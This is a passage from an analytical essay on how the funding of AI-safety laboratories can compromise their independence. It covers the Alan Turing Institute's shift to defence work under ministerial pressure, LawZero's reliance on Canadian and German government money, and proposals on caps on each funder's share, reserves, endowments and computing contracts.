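| Loans | Equipment, if future income can repay them | Restricts spending, and may take assets after a default |
| Research contracts | Work that a customer wants | Chooses the questions and may ask for secrecy |
| Licence income | General costs | Makes research that sells more attractive than research that doesn't |
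| Donated computing | Training and testing models | Can end the supply or ask for early results |

Even a light-touch grant gives its funder a regular say in the work. ARIA wanted the laboratory to propose technical milestones, agree the final version with the programme team, and report on progress and costs every quarter. It also asked how the laboratory would keep most of its work and spending in the UK. These requests were reasonable for a British public agency, but a laboratory with a mission to serve humanity might sometimes do better research by spending half its budget abroad.

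Unrestricted money is especially valuable because it can pay for things that funders find dull. ARIA expected the laboratory's other backers to cover, among other things, organisational costs outside the research. Those costs would presumably have included the guardian's fees and the mission audit, so a laboratory that struggled to attract other backers would have been tempted to spend less on these safeguards.

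Donated computing may be the hardest gift on the list to give up, though it looks the most harmless. Suppose a laboratory has £9m a year in cash, and a cloud company gives it another £3m a year in computing. After two years, the researchers have written most of their software for that company's machines. If the company ends the gift, the laboratory loses a quarter of its resources and has to rewrite that software. The researchers will know this when they decide whether to publish a paper that criticises the company's AI models.

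### The Alan Turing Institute and its main funder

A funder can have a lot of influence over a research body without owning it, as with the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for AI and data science. The institute is a registered charity, and the Charity Commission's page *Trustees THE ALAN TURING INSTITUTE* has listed nine trustees. More than a dozen universities back it, but it relies heavily on the government, which in 2024 promised it £100m over five years.

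The institute's funder, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), part of UKRI, had already helped to reshape its constitution. In a foreword to a review by EPSRC (2024), Jean Innes, then the institute's chief executive, wrote that the institute had significantly updated its constitutional documents in line with the requirements of EPSRC and the review panel. The same panel recommended five more years of funding.

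This may well have improved the institute. According to Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute governance ‘not fit for purpose’* (2024), the reviewers thought its governance structure was holding it back. But requiring 75% of members to approve a change gives little protection if they all know that refusing could put £100m at risk.

In July 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, wrote to the Alan Turing Institute's chair, Douglas Gurr, asking it to concentrate on defence and national security. Its other work "would need to be reoriented", he wrote, as quoted in Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute refocuses on security following Peter Kyle intervention*. He also wanted executives with relevant experience. Holyrood's *Technology secretary demands national AI institute focus on defence* reports that the institute would continue to receive the money it needed for its reforms,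 but that the government might review its longer-term funding as early as the following year. This made a five-year funding commitment look uncertain after little more than a year.

The institute gave way within weeks. On 15 August, Innes and Gurr agreed to "step up" its work on defence, national security and sovereign capabilities (Times Higher Education, *Turing to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure*, 2025). In their reply, they called this a duty "at this time of national need" (quoted in The Stack, *Turing Institute lines up with UK gov's defence, security and sovereignty*). Innes announced her resignation in early September. Gurr left the following spring, after the government made him permanent chair of the competition regulator.

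Ministers did not cause all of the institute's troubles. In late 2024, 93 staff signed a letter saying they lacked confidence in its leaders, according to the BBC's *Minister tells Turing AI institute to focus on defence*. In April 2025, three months before Kyle's letter, the institute's chief scientist announced that only 22 of its 104 projects would continue. Computer Weekly therefore probably overstates the effect of Kyle's letter when it links the letter to the loss of 78 projects. UnHerd (2025) goes further and blames the later complaints on staff aggrieved that the institute had cut their work.

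That is a fair criticism of the institute, but Kyle didn't only ask for better management; he also chose the subject. The institute's strategy had covered health and the environment as well as defence, and in September it still planned to do more in all three areas, so the trustees had apparently not conceded everything.

The Charity Commission became involved because staff complained to it about governance and internal culture. Civil Society's *Commission assesses restructure concerns at Alan Turing Institute* reports the institute's reply that an independent investigation of an earlier complaint to UKRI had found no concerns. By the time Innes resigned, the Commission had opened a regulatory compliance case, according to Civil Society's *Alan Turing Institute CEO resigns amid government pressure* (2025). Opening a case is not a finding of wrongdoing by the trustees. The complaint did not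 directly raise how far a minister can redirect a charity by threatening its income, which is the most important question here. Trustees have to make their own decision, but they could reasonably conclude that more defence research was better for the charity than losing its largest source of money.

In April 2026 UKRI published a review that praised the Alan Turing Institute's science but found its strategic alignment and value for money "not yet satisfactory". UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* recommends a single mission with national resilience, security and defence at its core, external scientific advice, and board seats for important stakeholders. UKRI wanted a plan by September, for others to assess. Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026) reports that a review at the end of November found "positive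 progress" on value for money.

Williamson still wants some civilian research, including on weather forecasting, agriculture and disinformation. He argues that climate problems are also national security problems. This argument is a sensible way to protect a research programme when the funder's priority is security.

An elected government is entitled to decide what taxpayers' money buys, but a charity that wanted to make AI safe for everyone would have been just as exposed to such decisions. A guardian's veto over changes to the charity's objects would probably not have helped, because broad objects already allow defence research. The guardian could have refused to cooperate, but would then have needed to replace £20m a year.

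### LawZero's donors and governments

LawZero chose to be a non-profit so that it would be "insulated from market and government pressures", as quoted in BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. Its founder, Yoshua Bengio, doubted that commercial laboratories such as OpenAI would keep to their original missions, according to The Decoder's *Yoshua Bengio launches LawZero to develop safe AI systems*.

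LawZero launched in June 2025 with 15 researchers and nearly $30m. In *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI*, Waters (2025) names four of its donors: Schmidt Sciences, Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. Losing one of them would have hurt LawZero, but the others might have made up the difference.

In September 2026 the governments of Canada and Germany promised up to C$300m, roughly seven times as much. This is strong evidence that a non-profit can raise large sums. The money will pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and dedicated computing infrastructure in Canada.

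It also means most of LawZero's known funding now comes from governments, whose pressure it wanted to avoid. Canada is contributing C$150m and Germany €100m, or just over C$160m, according to TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*. If the only other money were the $30m from the launch, the two governments would supply almost 90% of the total. The real share is probably a little lower, because the Gates Foundation and the chip company NVIDIA have since become donors.

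So far, the governments seem to be paying for the research LawZero already wanted to do, but they also have national aims. In the announcement from LawZero (2026), Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, welcomes AI built "on Canadian terms", and his German counterpart hopes to strengthen technological sovereignty. LawZero describes its mission as developing AI as a global public good. That mission could conflict with the governments' aims if, for instance, LawZero wanted to share its best system with a country that Canada or Germany distrusted.

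Funding from two governments is safer than funding from one, because a new Canadian minister cannot redirect German money. But both governments might lose interest in safety at the same time, or decide they would prefer a commercial product.

LawZero (2026) announced its first six directors in January. Maria Eitel, who founded the Nike Foundation, is the chair. The others are Bengio, the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the former Rolls-Royce chief executive Sir John Rose and Valérie Pisano, who runs the Mila research institute. The first member of LawZero's global advisory council was the former Swedish prime minister Stefan Löfven, and LawZero now also lists Jacinda Ardern of New Zealand among its leaders.

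The board and the council are supposed to keep LawZero aligned with its mission, but their first-year priorities also included raising money and overseeing its computing strategy. Directors who have spent months persuading a government to give C$150m will find it hard to send the money back. It would help if two or three directors who take no part in fundraising reviewed the conditions attached to each large gift.

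LawZero is also close to Mila, another non-profit that Bengio founded. LawZero began there and called Mila its operating partner in its launch statement. These ties probably made LawZero much quicker to set up, but Pisano and Bengio should stay out of any decision about what LawZero pays Mila.

### Limit each funder's share

A laboratory's constitution can limit the share of its income that comes from any one funder. Suppose the limit is 40% and the other funders give £6m a year. The largest funder can then give at most £4m. If a company offered £9m, the laboratory would have to raise another £7.5m elsewhere before it could spend the whole gift.

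Few new laboratories could meet such a limit, because the first funder provides all the money until others join. ARIA would have supplied most of its laboratory's initial funding even after the laboratory met the 20% condition. The limit could start at 85%, fall to 60% after three years and reach 40% after six. Connected funders, such as a company and its founder's private foundation, or two agencies of the same government, should count as one.

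The laboratory should not have to turn away a large gift. If the funder agrees, it could put anything above the limit into its reserves. It would then have more money without hiring people whose jobs depended on another gift of the same size.

A longer funding commitment also helps, but only if the funder cannot easily withdraw it. The Turing's five-year deal did not stop a minister from raising the prospect of a review. A better agreement would let the funder stop paying immediately only after a serious breach, and require a year's notice otherwise. A rolling commitment, in which the funder always owes the next three years' money, is better still, because a minister who dislikes the research in 2027 cannot end its funding until 2030.

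An endowment is the most complete protection because the laboratory already has the money. But at a payout of 4% a year, a laboratory that spends £9m a year would need an endowment of £225m, more than twice the Turing's five-year award. A founder could more realistically endow only the roles that protect the mission. An endowment of £25m would provide £1m a year for the guardian, the auditor and a few senior safety staff, who would then not have to worry about what the largest funder thought.

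### How long reserves last

Suppose a laboratory receives and spends £10m a year, has £10m in reserve, and gets 60% of its income from one funder. If that funder leaves and the laboratory's costs and other income stay the same, it has to take £6m a year from its reserves, which will last 20 months.

If a laboratory's income and spending were equal before the funder left, a full year's reserves would last 12 months divided by the share of income lost, regardless of the laboratory's size.

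| Share of income lost | With six months' spending in reserve | With a year's spending in reserve |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20 months | 40 months |
| 60% | 10 months | 20 months |
| Five-sixths | About 7 months | About 14 months |

Limiting each funder's share protects the laboratory as much as enlarging its reserve. Halving the biggest funder's share from 60% to 30% doubles the time the laboratory can survive without that funder, and so does doubling the reserve.

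Twenty months is long enough to approach other funders, wait for their decisions and still give staff proper notice if nobody helps. If the trustees cut spending to £8m a year on the first day, the gap would shrink to £4m a year and the money would last 30 months. But the money could run out sooner if donors had restricted how some of it can be used. If they had given a third of the £10m for particular projects, the laboratory could not spend that part on other work, and without the spending cut the rest would last just over 13 months.

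A laboratory that saved 5% of its income each year would need 20 years to build up a year's reserves. Funders often prefer to pay for research rather than reserves, and some may see a large reserve as a sign that the laboratory doesn't need their money. So founders should ask for the reserve in their first negotiations, when funders are most eager to see the laboratory set up, and explain that it would let the laboratory refuse a bad offer.

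### Keep control out of computing contracts

The laboratory's contract with a supplier of computing power should give the supplier no seat on the board, no exclusive licence and no early access to results. The supplier should not be able to examine the laboratory's models or stop an experiment unless the work breaks the law or threatens the supplier's own systems. The contract should also give the laboratory the right to copy its data and model weights to another supplier before the contract ends, and enough notice to do so.

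These rights are useful only if the research can run somewhere else. A laboratory could spend perhaps a fifth of its computing budget with a second supplier, even at a higher price, so that its engineers have to keep the software portable. When it applies the limit on each funder's share, it should count donated computing as income, valued at replacement cost. Otherwise a cloud company could provide half of the laboratory's resources while appearing in the accounts as a minor donor.

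LawZero's partners in Canada, Hypertec and 5C, provide data centres, so they probably care less about what LawZero publishes than a company that sells its own AI models would. But data-centre suppliers usually expect to be paid, and a laboratory that pays for its computing will need more money from its other funders.
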